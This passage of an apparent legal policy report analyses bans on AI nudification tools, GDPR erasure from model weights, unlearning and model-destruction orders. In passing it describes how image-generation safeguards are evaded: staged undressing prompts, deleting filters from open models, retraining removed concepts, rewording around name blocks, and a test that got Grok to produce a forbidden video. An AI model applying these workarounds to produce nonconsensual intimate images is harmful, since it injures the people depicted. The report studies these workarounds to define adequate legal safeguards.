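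The provider of any other system breaks the ban only if two conditions are both met. The forbidden output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, capabilities or user features, "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Foreseeability does not depend on what the provider wanted or knew. A company that lets people change the clothes in uploaded photographs can foresee that some will try to undress the people shown, and few providers could plausibly deny this after the Grok scandal of early 2026.

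The regulation does not define "reproducible". It presumably excludes a freak result that nobody can obtain again, but a low success rate does not make a result a freak. If a prompt yields a forbidden picture in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. A user who can easily automate requests can therefore reproduce the result almost at will. A regulator would call the outcome rare if it looked only at single attempts, but reproducible if it looked at what a persistent user can achieve. The second reading fits the purpose of the ban better, since one successful picture is enough to harm the person depicted.

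The words about technical modification separate what users can do with the system as supplied from what they could do after changing it. Retraining the model on a large collection of explicit pictures is clearly a modification, while rewording a prompt or uploading a different photograph is not. Changes that take little work, such as deleting the filter from a downloaded program or loading a small add-on that somebody else trained, are harder to classify.

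### Which safeguards are reasonable and adequate

Recital 12 lists measures a provider could use: data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design and output controls, prompt guardrails while the system runs, content classification and filtering, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and notice and action mechanisms for reporting abuse and having the provider respond.

Data cleaning is a form of data removal. Refusal training changes a model's weights by teaching it to decline certain requests. It suits a chatbot that decides whether to pass on a request better than an image network, which cannot refuse. Most of the remaining measures are filters or ways of supervising users. The list does not mention weight editing, but it gives only examples, so an edit that met the general test would count. The recital also states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability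 to make such images. A provider can therefore comply even if the model's weights retain that ability, as long as users can't readily access it. The Munich court took a sharply different approach to memorised lyrics, treating the hidden content itself as the infringement.

The recital tests reasonableness and adequacy separately. A measure must be reasonable for the specific AI system. It is adequate only if it both aligns with the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevents the forbidden output or sufficiently reduces its likelihood. In a hypothetical market where leading services stop 99% of attempts, a competitor that stops 90% has probably fallen behind the state of the art. If the whole industry stopped only 60%, matching it would not be enough, because four in ten attempts would still succeed. Neither the article nor the recital sets a figure.

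A provider that stops updating its filters can fall into breach as the state of the art advances. Because the measures must work "demonstrably", the provider also needs evidence that its filters work, not only a description of them.

Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden output, but under the recital it is also enough to reduce the likelihood of that output sufficiently. The better reading is a duty of reasonable care with a high standard. "Reliably" need not mean "always", and the article requires only reasonable and adequate measures. The standard should be high because the harm is severe and little is lost when a system refuses to undress strangers. A strict regulator could still insist on the article's wording, since the article is binding law and the recital only helps to interpret it.

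The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including workarounds that need no significant technical modification. A filter that blocks "naked" but allows "remove the jacket", then "remove the shirt" and so on would fail this test, because asking in stages is an obvious workaround.

The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, including new ways around its filter. This duty arises once the provider has notice of the misuse, and it adds to the duty of reasonable care. A provider may not be in breach when a phrase nobody anticipated first gets past the filter, but it can be if it ignores a report of the problem. The provider must address the weakness that produced a reported picture as well as remove the picture.

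### The test applied to a hosted editor and an open model

Suppose a company runs a hosted photo editor trained on pictures from the web, including some nudes. The company can foresee users undressing people in uploaded photographs. If it did nothing, users could do this reproducibly and without modifying the system, so its compliance depends on what safeguards it adds. A prompt filter alone would be weak. The company could also check whether an upload shows a real person, or assume that every photographic person is real, and then check each output for intimate parts. The output check matters most because it works however the user phrases the request. It should also catch many face swaps onto nude pictures, which a prompt filter would miss.

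The company also keeps effective control over the system, so it can track misuse within the limits of data protection law. Köver points out that OpenAI and Google already block prompts that ask for naked pictures of a person, but that users can bypass them. Whether this puts either company in breach depends on whether an ordinary user could foreseeably get around the blocks and on what the company did when it found out.

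A developer that publishes its weights can't monitor users or update their copies. If it releases the model with a filter that anyone can delete in seconds, a regulator would have little reason to treat the deletion as a significant technical modification. The safeguards that matter for an open model are therefore those built into the weights. The recital lists data cleaning. It doesn't list weight editing, which serves the same purpose for a model that already exists.

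How much these measures help the developer of an open model depends on how regulators classify the short retraining that can restore a removed concept. If they call it a significant technical modification, the developer has a good defence, however easy the retraining is, because the model as published does not produce the images. If they focus on how little time and skill the retraining takes, few open image models that can draw realistic people could comply. The wording favours the developer because it refers to modification of the system, not the user's effort. But "significant" must exclude some modifications, and it is arguable whether it excludes those a beginner can make by following a tutorial.

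When misuse comes to light, the correction has to be reasonable for the system, and the recital lists open-source release as a factor to consider. After such a release, the developer could still publish a safer version, withdraw the old one from its own pages and notify the sites that host copies.

According to Köver, responsibility can also pass to a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, and the result is then treated as a new system. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had argued for this before the law passed. They reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a safeguard will never fail, and that a developer should not be liable for every conceivable use by strangers. This rule makes sense when the modifier is an identifiable company, but it helps the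 classmate much less if the modifier is anonymous and the modified file is on a server abroad.

The EU ban applies to AI systems, and a set of weights is not obviously a complete system, so it is unclear how far the ban covers model files. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), written for the Swedish internet freedom group Femte juli, notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open source does not apply to prohibited practices. In Alexandersson's view, someone who trains a LoRA to undress people becomes the provider of a prohibited system, and sharing that file in the EU is illegal, but it is less clear that the ban covers distributing general weights in the same way. That distinction is sensible, because an undressing add-on is made for an unlawful purpose, while the general model has many other uses.

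The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who uses a system in order to make the forbidden material, so accidental results don't count. It probably doesn't cover a student who makes a fake nude of his classmate at home, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity. The student would more likely face national criminal law. Alexandersson believes that private users like him do break Article 5, but he too expects national criminal law to handle most such cases.

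### Enforcement and criticism

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2 December 2026). The limit is the higher figure for most companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudifier business with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. Authorities can also force a system off the market, which is probably the greater threat to a company with no other product.

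National authorities enforce much of the ban. In Germany, this is the job of the Federal Network Agency, which Köver reports has received more than 40 new positions for its AI duties. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large platforms. These include Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on such a system, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

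The Commission also asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudifier apps from spreading. It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Users mostly find these apps through app stores and search engines, so going through those services may reach providers that no European authority can find.

The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the same day, open for comment until 8 January 2027. They are meant to explain how the ban applies, and will have to address terms the regulation leaves open, such as "reproducible" and "significant technical modification". The guidelines won't bind courts, which may interpret these terms differently.

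Some critics find the ban too narrow. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known to host sexual deepfakes or similar material. They linked 50 members to such sites, 46 of them women. Only eight, all women, had manipulated sexual pictures still online. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier. The headline finding, that about one in six women members is affected, therefore measures exposure to these sites more than the number of fake pictures made.

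The ban on AI systems does not clearly reach the owner of a gateway page, because the page contains only a portrait and a link, not an AI system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, including liability for failing to prevent the abuse.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported the ban and also proposed that any app that edits pictures, video or sound of real people should have to obtain those people's consent, with exceptions for art and satire. This would have covered an edited image of a classmate in a bikini as well as a fake nude. The final text requires a consent mechanism only for systems intended to make intimate material. A general duty would also be hard to carry out, since a box ticked by the user does not prove that the other person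 consented, and a real check would have to reach everyone in every holiday photograph.

Alexandersson worries about the opposite risk, that providers facing huge fines will refuse too much because a tool can hardly determine whether someone has consented. He also fears that governments will later use the same filters against other content, and that users will move to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. Excessive blocking is the strongest of these concerns, because the new provisions lack the European court's requirement in *Telekabel* that internet users be able to challenge a block. The narrow definition of intimate material limits the damage. Refusing to undress people in uploaded photographs blocks very little lawful editing, though refusing every swimsuit blocks more.

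### Grok and safeguards added too late

The ban became urgent largely because of Grok. X gave the chatbot picture-editing features in late December 2025. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the flood of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls that followed. Users could ask Grok in a public reply to alter a photograph a woman had posted herself, without uploading anything, and the result appeared on X.

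X first limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers. Payment records make users easier to trace, but they don't stop the system from producing the images. In mid-January the company announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This rule is broader than the later EU ban, which does not cover bikini pictures. It also shows that the provider of a hosted model can introduce a restriction within weeks without removing anything from the weights.

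Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Both acted under online platform laws that predate the new ban. The Commission asked whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before bringing Grok's features to the EU. That depends on whether X took reasonable care before the first complaint, so a good filter introduced in mid-January can't show that X took such care in the weeks without one.

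A Dutch court was stricter. In March 2026, after a lawsuit by the anti-abuse organisation Offlimits, judges in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent. xAI pointed to the measures it had already taken and argued that nobody could rule out all abuse. But Offlimits had created a forbidden video shortly before the hearing, which made it hard to accept that those measures were effective. As with the extra name that defeated the Guangzhou filter, one simple test was more informative than descriptions of the safeguards. An order to stop also leaves less room for an honest but imperfect effort than the EU ban does.

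### Minnesota's law and xAI's challenge

Minnesota was the first American state to ban nudification tools. Its House passed the law 132 to 1 and its Senate 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The law took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate a realistic image that shows an identifiable person's intimate body part when the original photograph did not, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

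This definition closely fits cases where a user supplies a photograph, because it compares the result with the original. Unlike the EU ban, the law has no defence for adequate safeguards, so it imposes a duty of result. Victims can sue, and civil penalties can reach $500,000.

xAI sued on 27 July, days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law* summarises the complaint. xAI did not dispute the state's interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without consent. It objected that the law covers pictures the person agreed to and pictures with artistic, medical or political value. It also complained that the law has no safe harbour, meaning no protection for companies with policies against such use, and that its definition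 would catch shirtless men and people in swimsuits.

The complaint about consent is strong, because a law meant to protect the depicted person has less reason to stop her from making the picture herself. The complaint about the safe harbour is more debatable. A state can reasonably argue that a hosted provider can switch off the feature, and that the provider's good record does not help a person whose picture got through. The same rule would be much harsher for an open-weight developer, which cannot switch off the feature once people have the weights.

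European legislators addressed both objections in Recital 14, which defends the EU ban as a proportionate limit on free expression and business on the grounds that it excludes consensual pictures and requires only reasonable and adequate measures from providers of general systems. American courts apply a different constitutional test, but the comparison suggests that a safeguard defence can help the ban survive a challenge as well as help the company.

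The trial court refused twice to suspend the law. When Judge Donovan Frank denied a preliminary injunction on 4 September, he found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had by then changed Grok in Minnesota and that the judge took the changes into account. The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

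On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, so it is unclear whether the judges were troubled by the missing safe harbour, the consensual pictures or something else.

### Laws that depend on what a tool is for

Several other laws focus mainly on what a tool was built or sold to do. British law punishes both people who make fake intimate pictures and suppliers of the tools. Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create such a picture of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. This covers the student at home, whom the EU ban probably misses. In the Crime and Policing Act 2026, Parliament also created an offence of making or supplying intimate image generators.

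An offence of that kind fits a nudifier app, or a LoRA trained to undress people, much better than a general photo editor with a weak filter. For a general provider, concept removal would matter mostly as evidence. It would be very hard to portray a company as a supplier of intimate image generators if it had removed nudity from its model or blocked it, and easier if it had advertised its lack of filters.

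Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's likeness whether or not the picture is sexual, and extends the state's older protection of name and image to the voice. It makes a person liable for distributing a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. A program that imitates one singer's voice fits that description. A general music generator that can be made to imitate her normally does not, even without a filter, because it does many other things. Removing the singer from the generator would therefore do little to change the developer's liability for the tool. People who publish the imitation may still be liable under other parts of the Act.

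The NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance, partly filling the gap that the U.S. Copyright Office identified in 2024. Under the 2025 text, suppliers would be liable for tools designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. This rule would not cover general-purpose models, and the bill deals with replicas made by those models mostly through a complaints procedure for platforms. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

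In 2025, Denmark's government proposed to protect likeness through the Copyright Act. People could object when others share realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice without consent, with exceptions for satire and parody. The change was planned to take effect on 31 March 2026. It would cover a realistic fake of the classmate at a party she never attended, which the EU ban doesn't. But it would apply to sharing an imitation, not making one, so it would place no direct duty on a developer to remove anything from a model.

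| Law | When the supplier of a tool is liable | Effect of a good safeguard | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | The tool is meant for intimate deepfakes, or they are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and safeguards are inadequate | Can make a general-purpose system lawful | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| Minnesota | A user can generate the forbidden picture | Fewer breaches, but no defence | On hold during xAI's appeal |
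| UK offence on generators | Someone makes or supplies an intimate image generator | Evidence that a general tool has another purpose | Passed in 2026 |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | The tool's main purpose or function is unauthorised likenesses | Evidence of purpose | In force since July 2024 |
| NO FAKES bill | The tool is primarily designed for unauthorised replicas of particular people | Evidence of purpose | Not passed |
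| Danish proposal | No specific liability for tools, since it targets sharing | Little direct effect | Proposed in 2025 |

These differences determine whom the classmate can hold responsible. If a hosted service undressed her in a photograph, she can complain about the provider under the EU ban, and the provider must then defend its safeguards. If a fellow student used an open model at home, the student could be prosecuted under British law, but a case against the model's developer would be difficult under any of these laws now in effect. If the picture shows her fully clothed in an embarrassing scene, a general likeness law such as the Danish proposal would help her more than any ban on nudification.

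## Data protection erasure requests and orders to delete models

Data protection law gives the classmate a claim that does not depend on nudity, fame or commercial use. If an image service has kept the photograph a fellow student uploaded, or the altered picture, she can ask it to delete them under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). To comply, the service only has to find and delete the files. It is much less clear whether the same right lets someone demand a change to a model's weights.

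### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) erase their data without undue delay. They must have a listed ground, for example that the controller no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent they have since withdrawn. People can also object to processing based on the controller's "legitimate interests", a legal basis that developers often claim when they train on public web pages. The controller must then erase the data unless it has overriding reasons to keep it. Exceptions protect freedom of expression, some research and the defence of legal claims, among other things.

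The duty to erase personal data under Article 17 of the GDPR usually starts as a duty on notice, because the controller acts after a request, though authorities can also order erasure without one. Once a ground for erasure applies and no exception does, it becomes a duty of result, meaning the controller must actually erase the data. Article 17 has no general exception for requests that are expensive to fulfil, so if a model's weights contain personal data, a developer could in principle have to retrain the entire model for one person.

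### Whether weights contain personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, the German city-state's data protection authority, argues in the discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models do not store personal data. A language model breaks text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training makes "ller" more likely than "he" to follow "Mü" in some contexts, and "he" more likely in others, where it forms "Mühe", the German word for "effort". The European Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but these point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. In the Commissioner's view, word fragments and the probabilities that link them do not.

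This argument would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data, because the file stores a name as a series of codes for letters, none of which refers to anyone. The information lies in the order of the codes. If a model completes "Mia Müller lives at" with her real address every time, its weights determine that order just as effectively as the file does.

The Commissioner's argument about effort is stronger. Under the Court's case law, data is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extracting training data from a model takes expertise, and the attacker normally needs the original data to distinguish a memorised fact from a lucky guess. One research team spent only about $200 on its queries, but the Commissioner replies that this excludes skilled labour and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes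 of text. The effort required matters less when the person asking already knows the facts, as Mia Müller knows her own address.

On the Commissioner's view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not for the model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position five months later. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. Whether a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, depends on the particular model. Two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person in the training data:

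- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether deliberately or by accident

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have access.

Suppose a developer trains a model on data about 10 million people, and the model gives one man's home address to anyone who asks but reveals nothing about the others. The model is not anonymous, because the chance of extracting that man's data is 100%, even though the average chance across all 10 million people looks insignificant at one in 10 million.

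The EDPB requires authorities to consider direct access to the model, so filtering its outputs is not enough to make it anonymous. It also expects a public model to withstand more testing than one that only a company's employees can reach. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the kind of attack tested. If a developer cannot document its claim that a model is anonymous, an authority may treat the lack of documentation as a breach in itself. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. By the same reasoning, an add-on trained on pictures of the classmate would contain her personal data.

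Not all German authorities share Hamburg's view. When opening a consultation, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position, arguing that the only personal details a model contains are the few it memorised because they appeared often, and that the right prompt is needed to retrieve them. Whether anyone is likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. This position best fits the evidence on memorisation, since models retain some passages and not others, and it is compatible with the EDPB's test.

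The disagreement also affects companies that use someone else's model. In Hamburg's view, a developer's unlawful training does not make it unlawful for another company to use the model. The EDPB expects that company to appropriately check how the developer obtained the personal data, if the model still contains any. But if the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use.

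Unlearning could therefore help a developer more under data protection law than under copyright law, where Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that it cannot cure unlawful training. But the developer would have to make the model anonymous for everyone in the training data. Removing one person's data might satisfy her erasure request, but the GDPR would still apply to the model if it held data about others.

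### What the French authority accepts instead of retraining

The French data protection authority, CNIL, has given the most detailed practical answer. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) accepts that erasure rights apply to models that are not anonymous, and treats large language models as generally not anonymous. It also lets developers refuse requests whose cost would be disproportionate.

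The first step is to find out whether the model has retained anything about the person. Herbold, Valerius and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications*, argued that the right to erasure applies to a model only if the person can show that it reveals their data. That would be hard for someone who does not know which prompts to try. CNIL puts more of the work on the developer. It recommends that the developer follow a set procedure for querying the model with carefully chosen prompts, though the developer may ask the person for prompts that revealed the data. If the developer can't rule out memorisation, it should tell the person so.

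CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy. A developer that still has the training data can delete the person's records and combine the request with others in the next scheduled retraining. The GDPR normally allows one month to respond, with two more for complex or numerous requests. If retraining takes longer, the developer can use a filter in the meantime.

A filter can also serve as a longer-term substitute if retraining would be disproportionate. The developer must then demonstrate that the filter is effective and robust, which CNIL explains as meaning that people cannot circumvent it. Few filters would meet that standard if it were read literally, because users can reword prompts. It is more workable to judge filters as CNIL judges safeguards elsewhere, against the means people are reasonably likely to use. A filter that anyone could bypass by using a nickname would still fail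 that test.

CNIL prefers general rules to a blacklist of people who have made requests. A service that doesn't need to produce personal data could detect names and other identifying details in every output and replace them. A developer that does need a blacklist has to keep it secure and check whether gaps in the outputs reveal who is on it.

To decide what is proportionate, CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm it could cause against the cost of the remedy. In one example, a public figure asks to be removed from a language model that accurately describes their public role. The developer can in principle refuse, because retraining is very expensive. In another example, a model built for insurers reveals how much one person received in a settlement, and the developer must in principle offer a solution.

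CNIL justifies this balance by linking erasure closely to the right to object, which allows a controller to rely on overriding reasons. The justification is weaker when the developer processed the data unlawfully, because Article 17 lists unlawful processing as a separate ground for erasure with no such balance. A court could accept that retraining costs too much and still require the developer to pay for it, because the developer had no right to use the data.

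CNIL warns that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today. Methods such as MASC, which sharply reduced word-for-word memorisation of particular books, already make it harder to argue that retraining is the only way to change the weights.

CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) describes a further option for hosted providers. Even if a model is not anonymous, the use of a system built around it may fall outside the GDPR if nobody can reach or reconstruct the model through the system and attack tests show that the chance of extracting personal data is insignificant. Developers of open-weight models can't use this option for the copies they publish, since everyone who downloads one has direct access to the model. If someone later extracts data from a system that its provider thought safe, the provider may have to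 report a data breach within 72 hours, and CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

### A service that blocks a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer and showed an error message when it tried to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. Users found that several other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely linked to sexual harassment. OpenAI did not explain each block, so it is unclear which of them followed legal requests.

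A name is a poor way to identify one person. Suppose a woman called Anna Schmidt asks a chatbot provider to erase her data, and the provider blocks every output that contains her name. If 1,000 answers a month would have contained the name and only 50 would have been about her, the other 950 blocked answers would have been about fictional characters or other people with the same name.

These errors can seriously inconvenience another Anna Schmidt. She cannot use the chatbot to improve her CV, her child's teacher cannot use it to draft a letter to her, and an assistant that summarises emails may stop at her signature. She made no request, and the error message gives no reason for the failure or information on how to appeal. Anyone could also stop the chatbot from summarising a web page by adding her name to it.

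The block leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it does not erase the data of the woman who asked for erasure. A user could still get the same facts without her name by asking about "the headteacher in Lübeck who resigned last spring", or by asking the chatbot to give only initials.

The provider must also protect its new list of people who requested erasure. If blocking a name produces a visible error, the list is exposed to anyone who tries enough names, as users did in 2024. This may draw more attention to people who requested erasure to avoid it.

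A narrower filter could block only answers that combine her name with her town, her job or the disputed claim. This would let through most of the 950 harmless answers, but the provider would have to store more information about her. CNIL's general rules avoid the list, which works well for a cooking chatbot but badly for one that answers questions about the news. Blocking the name alone might be defensible for a few weeks while the provider prepares something better, but as a permanent measure it would probably fail CNIL's requirement that people cannot circumvent the filter.

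### Complaints and decisions against AI companies

The best-known complaints concern false statements about people, which erasure is poorly suited to fix. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date, explaining that correction was not possible.

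In March 2025, noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen (noyb, 2025). ChatGPT had generated a false story that he murdered two of his children and went to prison for it, mixed with details that resembled his real life. The complaint relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that such an output counts as personal data if it appears factual, but not if it is evidently fiction.

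Deleting Holmen's records from the training data would not have removed the false murder story, because ChatGPT had made it up. Deletion might even make such inventions more likely, since the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* suggests that a gap in the training data may have made the chatbot more likely to invent a story. After an update, ChatGPT began to search the web when users asked who someone was, and noyb credits this change with ending the false claims about Holmen. More information about him seems to have produced a more accurate answer. Holmen still feared that the model had retained the false story, and the outputs alone could not show whether it had.

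The Irish Data Protection Commission is now handling Holmen's complaint, because OpenAI has its European base in Ireland and the GDPR puts one lead authority in charge of a company's cross-border processing. A Rome court annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI under the same rule in March 2026. The Italian authority had imposed the fine in November 2024 for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, among other breaches, but Ireland had become the lead authority nine months before the fine. The court did not consider whether the training was lawful, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Italian decision was the only final one that any European authority had issued about ChatGPT's launch. It did not concern a request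 to remove someone from the model's weights.

European authorities have achieved more by negotiating. In June 2024 the Irish Commission persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later, after improving the objection process, removing identifying details from the data and adding output filters. In September 2024 X agreed to permanently stop using EU users' public posts to train Grok, after the Commission took it to court. When people object before training, a company can leave their data out instead of having to find it in the weights later.

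In May 2026, Canadian federal and provincial regulators found that OpenAI had not given everyone an easily accessible and effective way to see, correct and delete their personal information, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*. The regulators also found that OpenAI's original training had broken Canadian privacy laws, partly because the company collected too much personal information.

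### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than European authorities by ordering companies to destroy what they built with improperly obtained data. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data it had deceptively collected from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from that data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because the company must give up the product as well as the data.

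The FTC applied this remedy to face recognition in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The agency alleged that Everalbum had used faces from customers' photographs to develop its technology without proper consent, and had kept photographs after promising to delete them. The company had to delete the models it had developed from those photographs and confirm this in a sworn statement. A 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app from WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), required the company to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete images from its face recognition system, along with the algorithms developed with them.

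In these cases the disputed data was central to a specialised product, whereas it may be a tiny part of a general language model's training data. If 1,000 of a model's one billion training documents contained unlawfully collected data, destroying the model would also destroy what it learned from the other 99.9999%.

European law may allow the same remedy. The EDPB states that an authority can order a developer to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. If this is not possible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided the order is proportionate. It may consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, what is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining.

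### Unlearning in place of deletion

No authority appears to have accepted unlearning as a substitute for destroying a model. The EDPB comes closest, as it suggests that developers let people report memorised data and consider unlearning techniques in response. But it lists these measures among safeguards that go beyond what the GDPR requires, which can help a developer show that its legitimate interests outweigh people's rights. CNIL describes unlearning research as promising, but the remedies it names are retraining and filters. The FTC has sometimes offered an alternative to destruction. In 2024 it let the location data broker X-Mode keep data and products it would otherwise have had to destroy, if the company obtained people's consent or removed what identified them, though that order did not involve unlearning.

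Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) argue in *Forget Me Not?* that regulators should match the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning for a limited breach to destruction of the model for a serious one. Targeted unlearning makes sense for a developer that collected a few thousand records by mistake, since destroying its model would punish it and its users far more than the breach warrants. It is less convincing for a company that deliberately built its product on children's data. If that company only had to unlearn the data, it would keep the customers and revenue it gained, and others would have little reason to ask for permission first. Hutson and colleagues also warn against letting incomplete technical fixes replace accountability.

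Deleting a model is also easier to check than unlearning. A regulator can require a sworn statement that the files are gone and punish a false one, though it must also ask about copies, compressed versions and other models trained from the original. After unlearning, the model still exists, and testing it with prompts alone cannot show that the data is gone, because removed facts can return after further training.

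Unlearning can expose the person it is meant to protect. Hutson and colleagues point to experiments in which attackers compared a model's behaviour before and after unlearning and inferred whose data the developer had removed. A hosted provider can reduce this risk by withdrawing the old version, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, because anyone who kept the earlier file can still compare it with the new one.

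## Concept removal compared with notice and takedown

If a student uses an AI image service to make a fake picture of a classmate and posts it on a social network, the classmate can send the network a link and ask it to remove the picture. Under this process, called notice and takedown, a host (a service that stores material for its users) avoids liability for material by removing it after a complaint. The host doesn't need to know how the student made the picture, and nobody has to change a model. But the student can still use the image service to make another one.

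### The American copyright scheme

Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 1998, protects online services from paying damages for copyright infringement when they carry data, keep temporary copies of it, store material for users, or link to material elsewhere. Section 512(c) covers storage. A host keeps this protection, known as a safe harbour, if it doesn't know about the infringement or removes the material promptly once it does. It must also appoint an agent to receive complaints, and must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

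A valid notice identifies the protected work and the infringing material precisely enough for the host to find it. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. If Disney writes only that a site contains pictures of Darth Vader, the letter doesn't give the host the knowledge that triggers its duty, because it doesn't locate any of the pictures. Guidance on jury instructions from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains in *Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Limitation on Liability* that actual knowledge means knowledge of the specific infringing material.

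The user who uploaded the picture can send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. The host must restore the picture 10 to 14 business days later, unless the complainant has gone to court by then. A host that follows these steps is protected from claims by either side. Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false notice or counter-notice owes damages to anyone harmed as a result.

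Hosts must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances. But they don't have to monitor their services to keep the safe harbour, so if another user uploads the same picture, Disney usually has to complain again.

### European notices and stay-down

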